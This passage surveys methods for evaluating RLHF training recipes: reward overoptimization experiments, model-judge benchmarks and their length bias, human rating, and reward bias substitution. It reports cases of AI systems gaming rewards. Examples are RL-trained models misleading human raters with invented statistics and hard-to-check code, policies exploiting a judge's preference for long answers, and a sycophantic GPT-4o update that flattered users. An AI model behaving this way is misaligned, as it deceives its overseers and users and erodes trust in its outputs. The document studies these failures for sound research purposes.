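Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so each further gain requires choosing from a much larger pool. The policy can be only as selective as the KL budget allows, and the preference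 data limits how accurately the best answers can be identified. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, more optimization gains little and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.7.

In the experiments, the gold model came from the Llama family and the proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, came from the Qwen family. Using different families partly addresses a concern that Gao and colleagues raised about their own design, that reward models may be too similar to one another. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold gain with the smallest proxy closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the gains grow slowly than that they follow this exact formula.

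These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per prompt, all written by one fixed model. The results can help a team decide how far to optimize against a reward model, but they don't compare training algorithms, because no policy was trained.

### Ablations scored by a synthetic gold

Other teams have used the same design to compare recipes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold model. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

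They combined the five scores into a reward for the policy in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose three reward models give one answer 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, and another answer 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3.1, because one model gave it 6.0. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 3.0 to 2.0, and by the mean with a variance penalty of weight 0.5, 3.1 to 1.7.

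With flipped labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-n sampling by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In RL, the two cautious combinations reduced overoptimization on their own, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered performance. So the penalty was more useful with an ensemble than it had been in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

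Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the policy update and kept a single reward model. If the reward model wrongly places a poor answer just above the group's average, the answer's advantage is positive and the policy learns to produce more like it. For each answer $j$, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the weights in the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign:

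$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar{h}$ is the group's average representation. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold set from the current batch. An answer with $\Delta_j$ at twice the threshold gets half its usual weight. If $\Delta_j$ is below the threshold, the answer's update reverses direction.

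The next table gives win rates against human-written answers, as scored by a gold model. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble uses Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO optimizes against a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
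| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The gold score revealed failures that were not visible in the training reward. On summaries with the Pythia model, Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then collapsed while its proxy reward kept rising. Even the peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward. On general instructions, the smaller Qwen model gave worse answers after Dr.GRPO training than before it.

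The ranking by gold score varied between settings, though. SignCert-PO came first in three of these four columns, but BSPO beat it by 12 points in the other. The ensemble did worse than plain Dr.GRPO on all three sets of summaries, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, but it beat Dr.GRPO on instructions, and their experiments used general instructions. Ono and colleagues also used three smaller reward models instead of five full-sized ones, but larger ones did not fix the ensemble's poor results on the Pythia summaries. The difference in task is therefore the more likely explanation for the conflicting results, although several of the ensemble's results come from a single run.

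Both teams also used the gold model for tuning. Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave each method its best final performance, and Ono and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters by gold win rate. This treats the methods alike, but it gives each one help it would not have in practice. A team that tunes on a real judge in the same way starts optimizing against it.

### Judge benchmarks

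Outside such experiments, teams cannot define the gold reward, so they usually have a strong commercial model compare answers to a standard set of prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are widely used benchmarks of this kind.

In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

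Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them on seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 hard ones across 250 topics. A judge model writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, giving 1,000 judgments per tested model. A statistical model then converts the judgments into win rates, counting heavy losses more than narrow ones.

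This procedure separates models well. Li and colleagues found that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older benchmark. That precision helps when two recipes differ only slightly, but a judge with a consistent bias can separate models just as confidently. The selection of prompts also matters for writing and advice, because filtering for difficulty left mostly well-defined technical problems, and topics such as flirty texting strategies got low scores.

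Models that answer prompts well also tend to judge answers well, which is a reason to expect a stronger model to be a better judge. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models on both abilities, using GPT-4o as the reference for each. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts. That result is partly circular, because a model could do well on both by favoring the same kinds of answers as GPT-4o. A better test used human preference labels. Across 23 models, agreement with those labels had a correlation of 0.81 with position on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes.

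### Removing length and style

AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers so strongly that telling a model how much detail to give could greatly change its score. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Length control is an attempt to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit this equation to the judge's preferences:

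$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ describes how the judge responds to length. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The logistic function turns the total into a probability. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this probability over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero.

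Correcting for length can change which model wins. Suppose the strength terms add up to −0.2, the length term is +0.7 and the difficulty term is zero. The model wins 62% of the time with the length term included, but only 45% with it removed.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the verbosity test ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RL from human feedback, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that some had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. But the correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

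Chatbot Arena's operators applied a similar correction to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024), adding terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length term divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

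Neither correction separates padding from useful detail. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better, in which case controlling for length removes some real quality. This is a serious limitation when the ablation changes length. A length-controlled win rate estimates which recipe the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long, but users will get answers of the length each recipe produces.

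### Agreement with human rankings

When these benchmarks came out, their rankings closely matched human preferences. Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Li and colleagues reported a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard, though the rank correlation was 93.2% in their comparison of 20 leading models. Testing a model cost about $10 on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard, so a team could afford to score every variant of a recipe. If a judge ranks dozens of models in nearly the same order as thousands of voters do, it seems reasonable to trust it to compare two new ones.

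By November 2025 the agreement looked weaker. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared several benchmarks with a style-controlled Arena ranking from April 2025.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, 23 models |
| --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 |
| IFEval, lenient marking | 0.919 |

Length control no longer improved AlpacaEval's agreement with people. IFEval agreed with them more closely than both judge benchmarks, though it uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers obey instructions, such as those about format. Its lead over Arena-Hard is small and disappears when the Arena ranking does not control for style, so the result does not establish that format checks are better than judges. It does show that a high correlation with human rankings is weak evidence that a benchmark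 measures what people value, because capable models tend to do well on many tests, and any of those tests will put them in roughly the right order.

Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the correlations fell because the newer models are stronger and harder to tell apart. If so, ablations would be harder still to judge, because they usually compare models much closer in quality than those on a leaderboard. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest length-controlled AlpacaEval score of the 23 models, although eight of the others ranked above it on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o's verdicts also changed so often when the order of the answers was reversed that discarding the inconsistent cases removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of those on Arena-Hard. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for one position, but it can't recover a quality difference that the judge failed to detect.

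Leaderboard correlations are also weak evidence about errors that appear only when a policy is trained hard against a similar judge. Some policies have also received undeserved high scores from judges that weren't used in their training. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### When the judge is retired

A commercial judge model can be withdrawn, unlike a fixed answer key. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rubric rewards and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluation judge. They chose it over four other models because it agreed most often with human annotators, on 86 of 100 rubric decisions. Sonnet 4 was retired before they ran some of their additional experiments, so they rescored the models in those experiments with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

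On PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning, switching to the new judge lowered the starting model's score from 54.0 to 37.1 and the trained model's from 62.8 to 41.3. Both judges scored the trained model higher, which is reassuring, but its lead fell from about 9 points to about 4. Anyone who compared the trained model's new score with the starting model's old one would conclude that training had lowered the score by nearly 13 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that only scores within the same table are comparable.

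The newer judge, Sonnet 4.6, wasn't clearly better either. It matched the annotators on 81 of the 100 decisions and rejected more of the answers they had accepted than Sonnet 4 did. The difference between the two models could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a newer model from the same developer will match human judgment more closely.

Teams can limit the damage by saving every answer, so that a new judge can rescore the old recipes along with the new ones. They can also use an open-weight judge and keep their own copy, as Liu, Yu and colleagues could with gpt-oss-120b. That keeps scores comparable from year to year, but the policies being tested will keep improving, and teams will eventually have to replace the judge because it will no longer be stronger than the policies it grades.

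## The case for human judgement

Researchers test model judges by how closely they match human votes, so supporters of human evaluation would use the votes directly. A team that trains a model to write letters or give advice wants people to find the results useful. People can report whether they do, which a model judge can only predict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people are by definition more accurate than any model on questions of preference.

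On this view, a policy has done its job if it learns to please its users, even though one that learns to please a reward model may have gone wrong. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, made this argument when critics complained that companies tune models to its voters. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing."

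### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues ran the kind of comparison this view recommends. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then ranked the answers with each of nine reward models. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected answer. They then used DPO to train the Llama model separately on each reward model's pairs. The nine resulting policies differed only in the reward model, so this was an ablation of one part of the recipe.

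For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared answers from these policies and three untuned Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, or about 2,000 per model. A lead of $D$ points in Arena score means winning a share $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of comparisons.

The next table shows the votes alongside two tests of the reward models on hard prompts, from the team's online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. The first test measures how often the reward model picked the answer that a person had preferred. The second measures how closely its ranking of 20 well-known models matched the human ranking.

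| Reward model used in training | Agreement with individual votes | Rank correlation, 20 models | Arena score of trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
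| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best policy leads the starting model by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. The 95% intervals extend roughly 10 points either way, so the top four policies are clearly better than the starting model, but the order among those four is uncertain. Four of the nine policies did no better than the starting model, including one trained with the largest reward model in the experiment.

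Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, so a team that used the benchmark to choose one of them would have tended to choose a worse one. But a correlation across so few models, with such a narrow range of scores, is unreliable. RewardBench may still be good at weeding out poor reward models.

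Agreement with individual votes predicted the outcome best, and rank correlation had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 known models almost exactly as people did, but the policy trained with it did not improve. Frick and colleagues suggest that rank correlation may still be the right test for a judge used to rank models. Still, their result means that a scorer can reproduce a leaderboard and be a poor source of rewards.

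The experiment used one starting model and trained one policy per reward model, so the intervals reflect the sampling of votes but not variation between training runs. It also used offline DPO, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit its reward model than online RL does. Frick and colleagues limited the experiment to nine reward models because of the expense.

### What a human comparison costs

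Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid, but LMArena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and a team can't choose who votes. Most teams that want human ratings have to hire raters, and the price depends on the expertise they need.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $41 per 100 answers, or $93 per 100 usable answers after the researchers excluded unreliable workers, whom they still had to pay. Carefully recruited students cost $69 per 100. The writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) received $10 for scoring a set of nine texts, with two experts scoring each text. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgements of legal work. Each judgement took roughly five minutes and cost about $16, based on the researchers' estimate of $48,500 for the lawyers' time. *Metric Match*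 (2026) puts the rate for expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour.

Ablations need many such judgements because the differences are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, a team needs about 800 comparisons. These would cost around $750 at the crowd workers' effective rate and $12,600 at the lawyers', though the crowd rate is for a task much quicker than reading two long answers. A team testing eight changes to a recipe would pay eight times as much. Model judges are far cheaper, so teams are strongly tempted to let them do some of the rating.

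### Human evaluations that are partly model evaluations

Teams can bring models into a human evaluation at several points, including the choice of which responses people see. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-5.6 responds to distressed people when told to act as a friend or a therapist. Two model judges scored 8,930 responses, and two clinically trained annotators rated 60 responses from a sample that Chi and colleagues had balanced using one judge's scores. The judges' agreement with the annotators' average was substantial, between 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But most of the study's measurements still come from model judges. If the judge used for sampling failed to detect some kind of response, balancing by its scores would not make the annotators any more likely to see that kind.

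Models can also do some of the rating. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model and used its verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%. People rated the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. This is a gain for fact-checking, but the method has a weakness when used to compare recipes. A policy may have learned to make errors that the model accepts with high confidence, and no person would see those errors.

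Some researchers replace crowd workers entirely with language models, and some evidence supports this. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), panels of language models agreed with the original human coders more closely than crowd workers did for 11 of 14 published papers. Average agreement was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. Both figures are low, so the result reflects the difficulty of the tasks as much as the models' ability.

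Having people check a model's ratings preserves less human judgement than it might seem to. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in a model's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to experts, who caught 44% of the errors. The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the model was wrong and 17% where it was right, so even when they noticed an error, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

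### Raters who accept wrong answers

A team could instead pay people to judge every answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whether human raters stay reliable once a policy has trained on rewards that imitate human approval. They used tasks with known answers so they could check the raters' judgements as well as the models' answers.

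In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on such arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs. Raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

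The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program, which they could run. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RL, and they never saw the same question twice.

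| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RL | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Human approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points in the three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A team relying on these raters would have concluded that RL had improved the model. In the first setting, the raters chose wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

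The raters were no less careful after RL. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's answers were harder to fault. It supported wrong choices with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters resorted to tests, which the programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's more readable attempt passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed as soon as a rater tested it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

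This is a serious problem for human judgement as a check on learned rewards. The raters had no part in the training, yet they missed the policy's errors, presumably because the rewards were trained to imitate people with similar weaknesses. A fresh panel guards against errors peculiar to the reward model but not against those it shares with people.

It is less certain how far the result extends to writing and advice. A condolence letter has no correct answer, but advice about a lease contains many claims that a reader can't check in three minutes. Both models were small by current standards, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' skill or time limit.

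### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

The results of the offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the updated model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed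 the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team that tests each change separately can therefore get good results every time and still produce a bad model when it combines them, whoever does the rating.

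Human testers sensed a problem, although the episode is sometimes described as a failure of human feedback. The testers had spent a long time with the model, while the trial mostly recorded users' immediate reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

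### Picking the best of many variants

When a team selects a model because of its votes, the model's score is inflated even if the votes are sound. If $k$ equally good variants each get a score with standard error $s$, the highest score will on average exceed the true one by $c_k s$, where $c_k$ is about 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.5 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could withdraw the variants that did badly and publish only the best.

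To see how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but when a company publishes only the higher score, noise tends to inflate the published result.

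LMArena also rejected the much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulations, because they depended on an arbitrary spread between variants. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points. This is close to what the formula gives for a standard error of 5 points, and it seems a fair estimate for noise alone. A gain of that size hardly matters on a leaderboard that spans hundreds of points, but it matters a lot in an ablation, since the second, third and fourth policies in Frick and colleagues' experiment were only 9 points apart.

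The size of the bias also depends on how similar the variants are. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Their analysis mainly concerns fixed test sets, where identical copies would get identical scores, so picking between them would gain nothing. On Chatbot Arena, each copy gets different prompts and voters, so even identical copies end up with different scores. A team running its own human evaluation can reduce this variation by giving every variant the same prompts and raters.

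The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of votes and score it with another. LMArena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. Fresh votes correct for luck in the first set, but not for a bias that voters share. If voters enjoy flattery and the 27 variants differ in how much they flatter, the most flattering variant will win again.

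### Experts, time and tools

People who defend human evaluation can reply that these failures involve hurried or untrained raters. Chi and colleagues' study gives some support to using experts. It measured endorsement, where the model agrees with a user's account of who or what is to blame. GPT-5.6 did this more when told to act as a friend and less when told to act as a therapist. Ninety-four members of the public rated the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even when lay raters were asked to look for endorsement, a majority spotted it in only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained annotators had marked.

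A vote on helpfulness would have missed this difference between the two styles. But the experts supplied the reference here, so the lay raters could at best match them. The experts also agreed with each other only moderately on endorsement, at 0.40, while *RAVEL*'s writing experts reached 0.71. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that expert disagreement on subjective questions is part of what an evaluation should capture, not just noise to average away. If so, a team that hires experts still has to decide whose standards to use.

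More time would probably help. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions, so careful readers can evidently find the right answers, at least when no model is arguing for the wrong one. Practice also helps. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individual accuracy at unassisted fact-checking had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

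The evidence on tools to help raters is more discouraging. Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of their fact-checking model's output for the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. Search results and quoted evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. By the later round, the evidence no longer helped the more practised raters, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

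Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 items. Some raters saw three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with the two kinds of help. Teams hire people partly to catch a model's mistakes, but on the items that the model got wrong, accuracy fell from about 36% without help to 21% with either kind. The comparison was observational, so the tools may not account for the whole drop.

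### Asking again later

OpenAI's users judged the updated model on first impressions, and another reply is to ask people again after they have used the answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a model's responses immediately and again after acting on them. They often changed their minds, especially about accuracy and relevance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found the effect in its title in an experiment with 12 sessions over three weeks. A vote on a single answer can't detect that kind of harm, because the harm is to how users get on with other people.

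Longer trials need controls, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people's perceptions of a model's competence and usefulness depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation. A team that gave people a new model for three weeks and compared their ratings at the start and end could mistake the effect of familiarity for an effect of the recipe. It would need a second group using the old model for just as long. That is practical for comparing two finished candidates, but in a series of ablations the team would have to wait weeks for each round's results before starting the next.

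## The case for measuring many behaviours on the trained model's own answers

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update without measuring flattery. Some researchers doubt that a better judge or more voters would solve this kind of problem, because a recipe can change many behaviours and a single score can't show which ones changed. They would give each variant of a recipe a profile that covers the quality, length, confidence and flattery of its answers. They would measure these on answers the trained model writes rather than on a fixed collection of answers.

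*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) makes this case in the most detail. It studies a common kind of ablation, in which a team notices that its reward favours a superficial feature, such as length, and changes the reward to remove the bias. Most reward models have several biases at once. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five strong reward models and found biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence, the styles of particular models and the order of answers. A policy that can no longer earn reward by writing more may instead earn it by sounding more certain, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

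### Audit answers and trained answers

An audit set, such as RewardBench, is a fixed collection of prompts and answers that a team uses to check a reward model. The trained policy writes different answers, and training pushes it towards those the reward model scores highest. A correction that works on the audit set may fail on the policy's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. They had five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model to AlpacaEval prompts. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward models choose only among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model went from mildly favouring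 long answers to favouring short ones more strongly, and its new picks won only 48.2% of comparisons with its old ones. Another reward model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Most of these effects are small, and Lamparth and colleagues ran the correction at one standard setting without tuning it. The correction from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving the win rate for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

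Even a weakened bias can steer training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) corrects for length in a score that predicts whether an answer is correct. After the correction, the correlation between score and length shrank from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers and went from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. When the corrected score served directly as the reward, the policy's answers grew or shrank depending on how much of the correction the reward applied.

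Some habits first appear during training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained on problems where the position of the right answer followed a pattern came to favour option A, even on a test with randomised positions. The starting models' biases did not account for this, so checking only the starting models' answers would not have been enough.

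### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They classify the result by whether true quality changed and whether any superficial feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other superficial features stay the same | Another superficial feature changes |
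| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was partly useful. For example, a length penalty might remove steps the reader needed along with the padding. "No effect" means that the correction changed the reward but not the policy's average quality or its other superficial features.

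The outcome can also depend on which audit set the team used to estimate the bias. For example, a correction may work when fitted to human preferences but fail when fitted to a language model's preferences.

### Why an audit cannot tell these outcomes apart

The proof uses a very simple model of answers. Suppose each answer has a length $L$, a confidence $C$ and an accuracy $A$, all measured from an average of zero. Users care only about accuracy, so the true reward is $A$. The reward model mistakenly rewards all three features equally, and the team corrects it by removing length:

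$$\text{original reward} = L + C + A \qquad\qquad \text{corrected reward} = C + A$$

In the audit set, the three features vary independently and by the same amount. If they are normally distributed, the original reward scores the more accurate of two answers higher about 70% of the time and the corrected reward 75%, so the correction looks like a clear improvement.

The team then trains a policy with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. High-reward answers become more common, and so do any features that tend to accompany them in the starting model's writing. Removing length from the reward therefore also changes average confidence and accuracy:

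$$\Delta C = -\frac{r_{LC}}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta A = -\frac{r_{LA}}{\beta}$$

In the starting model's answers, $r_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence, and $r_{LA}$ is the correlation between length and accuracy. The next table applies the formulas to five invented starting models, with $\beta = 1$. The arrows compare training on the original reward with training on the corrected one.

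| The starting model's longer answers are | $r_{LC}$ | $r_{LA}$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful mitigation |
| Less confident, less accurate | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| Less confident, more accurate | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
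| More accurate | 0 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |
| No different | 0 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | No effect |

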